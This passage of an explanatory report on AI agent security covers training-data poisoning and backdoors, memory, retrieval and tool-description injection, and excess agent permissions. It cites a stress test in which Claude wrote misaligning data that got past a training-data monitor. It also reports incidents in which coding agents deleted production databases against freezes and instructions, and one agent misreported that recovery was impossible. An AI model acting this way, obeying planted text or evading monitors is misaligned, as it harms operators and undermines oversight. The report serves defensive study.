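This attack used about 100 million tokens of poison, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the amount to about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in that experiment, the rare string worked within 32 tries on only 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and they didn't test the file-path trigger at the lower amount. Still, the gibberish experiment doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent.

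The evidence on model size is also mixed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models picked up harmful behaviour more readily when fine-tuned, across 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. But when Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its competitor, clean instruction training removed more of the effect from larger models. About 40% of it remained at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. A backdoor may persist longer than a preference because ordinary training rarely affects it. These pretraining experiments used models far smaller than today's best, so they don't establish what would happen in those larger models.

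### When each example looks harmless

Poisoned data doesn't have to contain an obviously bad example. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow fault changes a model's behaviour much more widely. A filter can look for insecure code, but other data may have a similar effect without any such visible fault.

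*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic that produced data of this kind. The researchers had a Claude model write fine-tuning examples that had to get past a monitor like the ones that screen Anthropic's real training data, and also had to make a small research model misaligned when it was trained on them. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded. It mostly hid the harmful lesson in fiction and role-play.

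An outside attacker would rarely have such an advantage, and the monitor is only one of several defences Anthropic uses. But the result matches experience with prompt injection, where a detector that stops known attacks may fail against an attacker who can adapt to it.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) describes a different problem for screening. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 poisoned examples linked to the habit of answering in German. None of the examples contained any German, and the trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German on 72% of test prompts that contained the trigger, a person's name, and on none of the others.

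The clean examples helped the model learn what the poisoned examples had in common. A new clerk who sees only roofing invoices with a red stamp, all paid early, can't tell whether the stamp or the type of work was the reason. Unstamped roofing invoices, all paid on the normal date, would point to the stamp. Clarke and colleagues explain their result similarly. They suggest that, without contrasting examples, training did not push the model to connect the behaviour with the trigger.

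The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. In one test, the share of misaligned answers under a particular system prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the training set included clean examples, while the rate under a normal prompt stayed close to the untrained model's. An evaluation that used only the poisoned examples, or only the normal prompt, would have missed most of the problem.

Clean data doesn't usually strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier research on human feedback in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all harmful requests. In their own experiments, unrelated clean data also weakened the poison's effect. They tested only small models on data they had constructed, and they poisoned fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. But the results show that a developer can't always judge a batch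 of data without considering what it will be mixed with.

### Checking the data

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model. This helps only a defender who has access to both.

Provenance records list where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what has changed since. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows whether a download matches the original. Carlini and colleagues supplied patches that added this check to a popular dataset downloader. They also proposed copying pages at unpredictable times, or waiting for moderators to remove bad edits before using the text.

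These measures stop someone from swapping a document after its approval, but a fingerprint can't show whether the approved document was trustworthy. Recording only the website may also be too coarse, since a planted comment would be listed under a site the developer trusts. Provenance records are most useful after poisoned data is discovered, when the developer needs to find everything else from the same source and identify the models trained on it.

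Screening removes suspicious documents before training. If a backdoor needs 250 documents and a filter catches 99% of them, the attacker has to submit about 25,000. That is a real obstacle, but the estimate assumes the attacker can't find out which documents will pass. Hu and colleagues warn that their poisoned text looked like ordinary technical writing, which gives a filter little to detect. Developers should therefore check individual documents, look for patterns across the whole dataset, and test a model trained on the final mixture.

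Comparison with a trusted source can reveal changes too small to see in any one example. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, identified a planted trait by comparing a poisoned dataset with a clean counterpart. Few companies have a clean counterpart of the data they buy, but they can more easily compare a fine-tuned model with the original by giving both the same tasks. For example, a company could run last year's invoices through both versions of its agent and investigate every payment decision that differs. This might reveal a bias that fine-tuning introduced, but it wouldn't find a backdoor that the original model already had or whose trigger never appeared in those invoices.

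### Searching for the trigger

Some tools are designed to recover a trigger from the model itself. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* introduced a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The scanner extracts training text that the model has memorised, looks for recurring fragments and tests whether they affect the model in ways typical of a trigger. Its users don't need to know the trigger or the payload beforehand.

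According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual rate could still be as high as about 20%. When the payload was insecure code, which varies between answers, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters.

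The method is weaker when the trigger is an idea rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model, as the scanner does in its first step, and only one was related to the backdoor. A clean scan therefore makes some kinds of backdoor less likely, but it can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

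Backdoors are also hard to remove from a model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with a backdoor that made them switch languages, and found that the trigger relied on some of the same internal components that normally control the output language. Harabor and colleagues tried to suppress the backdoors in 16 models by altering their internal activity. No single adjustment worked across a family of models without breaking them. Adjustments based on the trigger worked better, but a company with a suspect model usually doesn't know the trigger.

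### What a firm can check when it only buys access

Most companies that build agents send text to a provider's model and get text back. They can't inspect the pretraining data or the parameters, so they can't run Microsoft's scanner or confirm that the provider screened its data properly. They also can't rule out a backdoor by testing. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in none of 10,000 test invoices, a perfect score on them doesn't show how the model would respond to that phrase.

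The company can ask the provider where the training data came from, how the provider screened it and whether anyone outside looked for backdoors. The company still has to take the provider's word for the answers, but a contract can make the provider responsible for them and require notice before the model changes. Without that notice, the company may be relying on tests of a model it no longer uses.

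It can also give a sample of invoices to another developer's model and examine the cases where the two models disagree. This helps catch errors and biases, and it could expose a backdoor if the sample happened to contain a trigger. But both developers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages, so agreement between their models is weaker evidence than it seems.

The company has much more control over the data it adds itself. If it fine-tunes the model through the provider's service, it can record who wrote each example, keep unchecked supplier text out of the training set and compare the fine-tuned model with the original. The documents and notes that the agent looks up later need separate checks, because an attacker can poison them without touching the model. For backdoors that nobody finds, Hu and colleagues recommend checking and restricting the agent's actions before they run. A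 limit on payments to new accounts, for example, applies whether a planted trigger or an ordinary mistake caused the bad order.

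## How do poisoned documents, memories and tools mislead an agent after training?

A soundly trained model can still act on bad information because the software around it keeps adding text to its context. That text comes from the retrieval store, the agent's saved notes and its tool descriptions, and anyone who can write to one of these sources can influence the agent.

### How a planted passage reaches the model

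Most retrieval stores search by meaning. Software cuts the company's documents into passages, and a small model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When the agent needs the rule on early payments, the software turns the agent's question into a vector, scores every passage by how close its vector is to the question's, and copies the few closest passages into the context. The agent then uses them to write its answer.

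Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of passage T for question Q as Sim(f(Q), g(T)), where f and g are the encoders and Sim measures how close the two vectors are, for example by the cosine of the angle between them. The score does not depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true. A planted passage therefore only has to be close enough to the question for the software to fetch it and, once in the context, lead the model to the attacker's answer.

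The researchers chose a false answer to each of a set of questions and added five passages per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The model gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. In this version of the experiment, the attacker could add passages but couldn't read the store or query the search software or the model.

Five passages in 2.7 million is a tiny share, but the model reads only the few that the software fetches. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the planted passages outnumber the fetched passages that contain the right answer. An encyclopedia may confirm a well-known fact on dozens of pages, but a company's document store may hold only one passage on a supplier's payment terms, so two planted passages could be enough.

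*AgentPoison* (2024) describes a way to put a backdoor in an agent's store without training a model, so that the agent retrieves planted entries when a query contains a trigger. The researchers tested the attack on three agents, and *SMSR* (2026) gives its end-to-end success rate as 62.6%. But the attacker has to write directly to the store, as Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note in *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), and the trigger has to get into a query. The attack therefore suits an insider better than an outsider who can only send email. *SMSR* also cites an experiment on an agent's store of past experiences, in which 10 of the 110 entries were planted and made up 48% of what the agent retrieved.

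### Planted commands and planted falsehoods

Planted text can be an instruction, such as an order to copy an outsider into every email, or a false statement, which contains no command for a detector to find.

Suppose that in March someone posing as the furniture supplier emails the invoicing address to say it has changed banks and give a new account number. No invoice is attached, so the agent pays nothing, but it saves a note of the new account without the sender's address. In April, the real supplier sends an invoice for €4,200. The software fetches the note because it concerns the same supplier, and the agent pays the thief. Everything the agent read that day came from the real supplier or the company's own systems.

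Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested attacks much like this one on five agent designs with long-term memory, each running on four models. In one attack, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. On average, the agents stored the planted material in about 98% of tests and acted on it in about 60%. Most of these designs almost never obeyed a standard prompt injection, so a good score on an ordinary injection test is weak evidence that an agent's memory is safe.

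The researchers also worded their attacks both as commands and as false facts or polite requests. When asked to look for injections, GPT-5.4-mini flagged 85% of the commands but only 6% of the other versions. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, flagged no attacks of either kind.

### Harm that arrives many sessions later

A session is one run of the agent with a fresh context. An ordinary injection loses its influence when the session ends, but a poisoned note saved to memory can return in any later session. *PerMIT* (2026) concludes that checking one turn at a time is not enough to defend agents with memory. Many agents also put memories in the system message, so a filter that screens only tool results never checks them.

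Das and colleagues tested how long a planted memory can remain effective. They built a simulated email assistant and sent it one malicious email, which the assistant read and saved to memory. The assistant then completed up to 100 harmless sessions before its user mentioned a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. An attack succeeded if the assistant then emailed the user's personal details to the attacker. After 100 sessions, attacks succeeded in 80–100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and in 15–85% with GPT-5-mini.

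Those attackers had the advantage of knowing the assistant's instructions, tools and memory design, and they used a program to refine each attack for up to 40 rounds. For two of the memory types, the results also varied widely with the order of the harmless sessions. Still, attacks refined against GPT-5-mini worked unchanged on the stronger GPT-5 in 70% of runs when the assistant used a retrieval store as its memory, but in no runs when it used Mem0, a system that extracts separate facts.

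*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single planted text through long series of tasks on five memory systems, using the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After a program tuned the text to each system, the range was 9–46%. When the tasks came from several fields and memory already held about 48 earlier conversations, the range was 0–5.3%. The context has room for only a few memories, so genuine ones can displace planted ones.

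Das and colleagues found no such steady decline over 100 sessions, probably because they always ended with the subject meant to trigger the attack, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every later task, related or not. A low success rate per task can still add up over a run. With a memory system called Memora, the attack succeeded in 5.3% of later tasks in the harder test, but at least once in 45% of runs.

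Businesses have already tried to poison the memories of deployed AI assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, hidden behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies wanted assistants to recommend them, and the effect varied between assistants. A supplier could use the same method to influence an accounts clerk who asks an assistant which firm to buy from.

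### Tools, skills and configuration files

Before an agent starts work, the harness usually puts a description of every available tool into the model's context. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed in its *MCP Security Notification* that these descriptions can carry attacks. The notification concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The researchers connected Cursor, a coding agent, to a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Hidden instructions in the tool's description led the agent to read the user's private keys and pass them to the tool. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full contents.

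In a second demonstration, the same kind of tool made the agent send every message to the attacker through a separate, trusted email tool. The agent didn't have to call the malicious tool, because its description was already in the context. A currency converter with no access to money could therefore influence the invoice agent's payments. Rankiteo's *Cursor, npm, Microsoft and Invariant Labs*, a secondary summary of a Microsoft warning, reports a demonstration in which an altered description of an "invoice enrichment" tool made an agent forward unpaid invoices to an outside server.

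Invariant Labs also warned that the operator of a tool can change its description after the user has approved it. Skills, which are text files of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent a particular job, have the same problem. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm AIR published a harmless test skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that the skill pointed to further instructions at a web address. AIR replaced those instructions after the review without changing the file that the scanners had checked. AIR sells security products, which is a reason to be cautious about its count but doesn't affect the method.

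Criminals have used skills too. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes skills for the agent OpenClaw that included two programs for stealing information from Macs. In August, Zenity Labs found that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, although a download doesn't show that anyone lost data. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) is part of a series that analysed 35,878 skills.

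Coding agents also load configuration files from the projects they work on. One such file, AGENTS.md, holds standing instructions for agents. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how a planted copy led agents to run malware. Some configuration files can do damage without misleading the model. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (AWS, 2026) covers a flaw in the software behind Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. If a programmer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically.

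A year earlier, an attacker had tampered with Amazon Q itself, adding malicious code that contained a prompt designed to make the agent erase data. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the extension's build system had overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add the code to the public source code, and the next release included it automatically. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the attacker's first submission to 13 July 2025 and the release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July.

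The tampered version passed through Amazon's own release process, but according to AWS, the attacker's syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, and no customer's systems changed. The company replaced the token and released a clean version, 1.85.0. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, counting every version since its launch.

### Write permissions and source labels

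The simplest protection is to limit who can write to the retrieval store. Only finance staff should be able to add payment rules to the invoice agent's store, and the agent should only read them. Memory is harder to protect this way because the agent has to write to it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that memory is most useful when an agent saves a great deal and retrieves it often, but that these habits also give attackers more openings.

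Das and colleagues measured this trade-off for four defences. The table shows their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a retrieval store as memory. The second column is the share of runs in which the attack succeeded after 100 harmless sessions, and the third is the agent's average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Main loss |
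|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | – |
| Save only what the user types | 5% | 89% | The agent forgets most of its own earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing from sessions that read email | 5% | 71% | The agent can't recall anything from those sessions |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Small losses in many tasks |
| Label untrusted entries and block sending | 0% | 71% | The agent can't reply to email it has read |

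The last defence puts an "untrusted" label on anything the agent saves after reading email. A session that retrieves a labelled entry becomes untrusted too, and the harness blocks all sending in untrusted sessions. This provably stops the attack however the model behaves, because a planted memory can act only in a session that retrieves it, and that session can't send anything. The proof assumes that the label follows the content everywhere, so the guarantee would fail if the agent could copy the text into an unlabelled entry.

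Labels help much less when the software uses them only to rank memories. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that gives less weight to unreliable sources, on 1,227 cases and ten models. With the defence, the agent still gave the attacker's answer in 52.4% of cases, down from 62.6%.

The invoice agent reads email in almost every session, so either of the two strictest rules in the table would leave it nearly useless. A company could instead have ordinary code write the agent's memories in a few fixed fields, such as the invoice number, the result and the date. Bank details would stay in the supplier database, where an email can't change them.

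### Reviewing what the agent saves

A company can also check each new memory before the agent saves it. Gao and colleagues found that this works best when a single entry is plainly harmful. An attacker can instead spread a falsehood across several entries that each look harmless, or plant an entry that matters only in a certain situation, such as when the agent writes a month-end report. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent gave the attacker's answer.

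| What the attacker planted | No defence | Consistency check on each new entry | Several defences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful entry | 45.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Several entries, harmless separately | 51.7% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| An entry that waits for a situation | 76.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |

The combined defences reduced accuracy on ordinary work only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%. Torres and colleagues also found that checking memories both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them works better than a single check. With their strictest rules for saving, the two checks cut the average attack success rate to below 12% on three of their four models and to 20% on the smallest. But they didn't test these checks against attackers who knew about them, and defences of this kind have often failed against attackers who adapt.

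People can also review memories. Microsoft advises users to review what their assistant has saved and delete anything they don't recognise. This is practical for a short list of plain sentences, but much less so for thousands of fragments. The invoice agent's reviewer could save time by checking only entries that mention bank accounts, approval rules or payment dates, and should see the original email beside each one.

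### Pinning, expiry and rollback

Version pinning means accepting one reviewed version of a tool or skill and refusing any changes until someone reviews them. The software compares the file's fingerprint with that of the approved version. Invariant Labs recommends pinning for tool descriptions, and it would also have blocked the code that attackers later added to the cloned skills.

Pinning fails if the approved file fetches fresh instructions from a link, as AIR's skill did. It also fails if the software doesn't check the fingerprint properly. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four leading coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, that AIR disclosed in September. The agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that the code they received matched it. Pinning also doesn't help when the approved version is already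 bad. A company that had pinned Amazon Q at 1.84.0 would have kept the tampered code and missed the fix.

Deleting memories after a set time limits how long a planted entry can wait. But a supplier may send only one invoice a month, so an expiry time long enough to keep useful notes may also keep a planted one until it is used. Yang and colleagues also found that agents often write planted material into new memories as they work. With a memory system called A-MEM, 40% of the retrievals that contained planted material included such copies, and 63% did after the researchers tuned the attack. If each copy gets a new date, the falsehood may never expire, so a copy should keep the date of the entry it came from.

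Copies also make the clean-up harder. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries from what the agent retrieved, 89–96% of the corrupted answers became correct again, depending on the type of attack. Deleting the planted entries may therefore work if a company acts quickly, but after many sessions, copies may remain when the original is deleted. It is safer to restore the whole memory from a date before the attack and then add back the later entries that someone has checked.

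To do this, the company needs dated backups and a log of the source of every entry. Restoring the memory won't bring back money the agent has already paid out, so the log should also record which memories the agent retrieved before each payment. The company can then find every payment the false note might have affected.

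## What can go wrong when an agent has more access than its task needs?

Unneeded access lets a small error cause a large loss, even without an attacker. In 2025 and 2026, for example, coding agents deleted the live databases behind two companies' software.

### Tools, permissions and freedom to act

OWASP distinguishes three causes: excess tools, excess permissions and excess autonomy. Each needs a different fix. If the invoice agent has a tool for merging duplicate supplier records, which its task never requires, the company should remove the tool. If the agent's lookup tool uses a database account that can also write, the company should keep the tool, because the agent needs it, but give it a read-only account. If the agent can pay any amount without asking, its tools and permissions may suit the job, but it needs a payment limit or an approval step.

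Fixing only one of these problems may not help much. Even without the merging tool, the agent could delete a record if its lookup tool accepts any SQL and its account has write access. An auditor therefore has to check what each account is allowed to do as well as which tools the agent has.

Agents also tend to use the extra access they have. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios. Six of the models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a weaker one would have done the job. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that when larger models were told how much privilege each tool has, their premature choices of over-privileged tools fell by half to two thirds. But most models mainly put off using the stronger tool until they had tried the standard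 ones. The paper concludes that software still has to enforce the limits.

Skills, which are instruction files for particular jobs, can also lead agents to go beyond their task. In *SkillScope* (2026), 7,033 of 16,743 test tasks (42%) triggered over-privileged behaviour, mostly because of the skills' written instructions. The researchers constructed the tasks, so this isn't the rate for everyday requests.

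### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege among its principles for designing secure systems. A program or user should have only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler with too much authority destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler, which translated programmers' code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had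 permission to write in that directory.

The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Least privilege would have reduced the damage, since the compiler needed to write only the statistics file in that directory. But a user could still have named that file and destroyed it.

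Hardy's solution was capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets proving that the holder may use a particular object. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user who had no ticket for the billing file couldn't give the compiler one.

For the invoice agent, an approved purchase order can work roughly like Hardy's ticket. If the payment tool pays only against open orders, every payment needs approval from finance staff, which no email can grant. This protection is weaker than a true capability because the agent can access every open order, so an email might still lead it to pay the wrong one.

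### How agents get excess access

The easiest way to connect an agent is often to let it use a person's login. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of GitHub, where programmers store and share code. One common type of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access, even if the user wanted help with only one repository. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, most companies let agents inherit people's permissions this way.

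Shared service accounts, which are logins that several programs use, cause a similar problem. The account needs enough access for every program, so each program also gets the access meant for the others. If the invoice agent shared an account with the payroll software, the agent could read salaries. The logs might also not show which program had acted. In a survey described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

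Long-lived tokens keep working until someone cancels them. An employee may create one for a small job and leave it in a file, where an agent that can read the file may find it months later.

Access can also spread when agents delegate work. The invoice agent might pass its own token to another agent when asking it to convert a currency, which would let the second agent make payments. The Frontier Model Forum notes that common login standards assume one authenticated person or machine, so they don't fit a chain of agents well. A safer system would give each agent in the chain no more access than the one before it, and usually less.

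### How much access goes unused

The closest published figures on how many deployed agents hold permissions they never use come from companies that sell security products, and they measure this only indirectly. Tenable (2026) found that 70% of the roles created for agents on Amazon's Bedrock service were inactive. A role is a set of permissions that a program can take on. An inactive role may not belong to any working agent, but an attacker could still try to use it. Tenable also found that 18% of organisations had overprivileged roles that Amazon's AI services could take on.

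Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), a joint study with Oso, found that 2.4 million workers left 96% of their 3.6 billion permissions unused over 90 days. The figure describes people, not agents, but it suggests how much unnecessary access an agent could inherit. A clerk who never opens the payroll folder is unlikely to delete it by mistake, but an agent with the same login might search every folder it can reach.

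### The invoice agent with broad and narrow access

Suppose the company could give its invoice agent either of these sets of permissions.

| Access | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The finance manager's whole mailbox; can write to anyone | The invoice inbox; can reply only to suppliers' addresses on file |
| Database | Read and change every table | Read the record and orders of the supplier whose invoice it is processing |
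| Payments | Any amount to any account | Open purchase orders only, paid to the account on file, up to €5,000 each and €20,000 a day |
| Approval | None | The clerk must approve anything above a limit |
| Credential | A token that never expires | A token that expires after an hour |

The same mistaken action then has different results.

| What the agent does | Result with broad access | Result with narrow access |
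|---|---|---|
| Reads €4,200.00 as €420,000 | The company pays €420,000 | The payment tool rejects an amount above the purchase order |
| Takes two branches of a supplier for duplicates and deletes one | The record disappears | The database refuses the deletion |
| Tries to email the supplier list to a stranger | Every supplier's bank details leave the company | The agent can't fetch the list or write to the stranger |
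| Tries to pay a forged invoice into a new account | The thief receives the money | The tool can't pay an account that isn't on file |
| Pays for eleven chairs when only ten arrived | The company overpays | The company overpays |

Narrow access limits what the agent can do when it makes a mistake, but it doesn't make the agent more careful. It doesn't prevent the overpayment for the chairs, because paying for chairs is part of the agent's job. Narrow access also causes delays, because a new supplier has to wait until an employee adds its account, and a large invoice has to wait for the clerk.

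### Deletions without an attacker

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent, which builds software from a user's descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change the live system, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that rolling the database back wouldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

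When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointed to a more basic failure: an agent working in development had been able to delete production data, the data the live software uses. The freeze evidently didn't remove that permission. Replit responded by separating development and production databases automatically, which limits the agent's permissions. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

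A coding agent caused a similar deletion on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

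The agent deleted PocketOS's data using a token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. The agent's instructions had told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

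Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab. Crane claimed that Railway offered no way to limit a token, but Abdelwahab says customers could restrict one to a workspace, project or environment. He admits that the process didn't make this choice obvious. These options limit where a program can act, but not necessarily what it can do there, so a token limited to PocketOS's production environment might still have been able to delete production data.

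Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested directly by programs took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to those as well. The delay would have helped even though the token was too broad and the agent ignored its instructions.

Newer models can make the same kind of mistake. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only some of the data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That shows these failures aren't isolated, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many agents were in use.

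### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

The forged-click flaw that Manifold Security reported in Claude for Chrome in July 2026 is a confused-deputy problem that an attacker could exploit. An extension with no access to the user's Gmail could use Claude's access if it could run code on Claude's website.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw remained after Anthropic partly fixed an earlier one called ClaudeBleed. In April, the security company LayerX had shown that an extension with no special permissions could control Claude. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to the nine built-in tasks. Other extensions could no longer write their own instructions, but they could still start the three tasks that read private data.

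The flaw was more serious when the user had given Claude more freedom. Manifold scored it 7.7 out of 10 when the user had to approve the task first, and 9.6 when Claude could act without asking.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report, saying that it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and found the vulnerable code still there. Anthropic had issued no patch by 14 July. A second weakness allowed the address used to open Claude's side panel to switch off all permission checks. Only the extension could set that address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit this weakness. Still, a setting that controls approval should be stored where neither the agent nor outside software can change it.

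### Credentials for one task and one agent

A company can reduce these risks by issuing a credential for each task and cancelling it afterwards. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies usually assign permissions by job role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can determine the necessary permissions when it assigns the task. The paper finds this feasible, and the protection doesn't depend on how capable the model is, because an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives.

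Permissions can only be as narrow as the task. If the clerk asks the agent to "deal with this morning's email", the agent may need permission to handle almost anything a supplier could send. A separate task for each invoice would allow much tighter limits. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that granting and revoking access for each task can make agents less useful for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day.

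An expiry time mainly protects against misuse of old tokens, such as the one in PocketOS's files. It wouldn't stop a nine-second deletion with a token that hadn't expired. Companies therefore need to limit what a token can do as well as how long it lasts.

Giving the agent its own identity lets a company set its permissions separately from an employee's, trace its actions in the logs and cut off its access without locking anyone else out. But it can also make the agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. If the agent may read every contract, a junior employee could use it to get one that only managers should see. For such requests, the system should check that both the agent and the employee have permission.

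### Programmable rules

Fixed permissions can be too broad for one task and too narrow for another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts permissions while the agent works. A policy lists which tools the agent may call and with what values, and ordinary software blocks any call that the policy does not explicitly allow.

In Progent, a language model writes an initial policy for which calls the agent may make, based on the user's request, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but any change that would add permissions needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that can decide certain logical questions exactly, compares the current and proposed policies. A malicious email may therefore mislead the model that writes the policy, but it can't add permissions without approval.

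On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. On ASB, another set of simulated tasks, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

In these experiments, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The low rates therefore came from the quality of the model-written rules, without a real approval step. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer didn't have to check many.

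The invoice agent might need approval more often. If each new payment required permission, the clerk would have to approve every invoice. A standing rule could allow payments against open purchase orders and leave only exceptions for the clerk. But a loose rule, such as one allowing any payment up to €5,000, would still let an attacker get the agent to pay €4,380 instead of €4,200.

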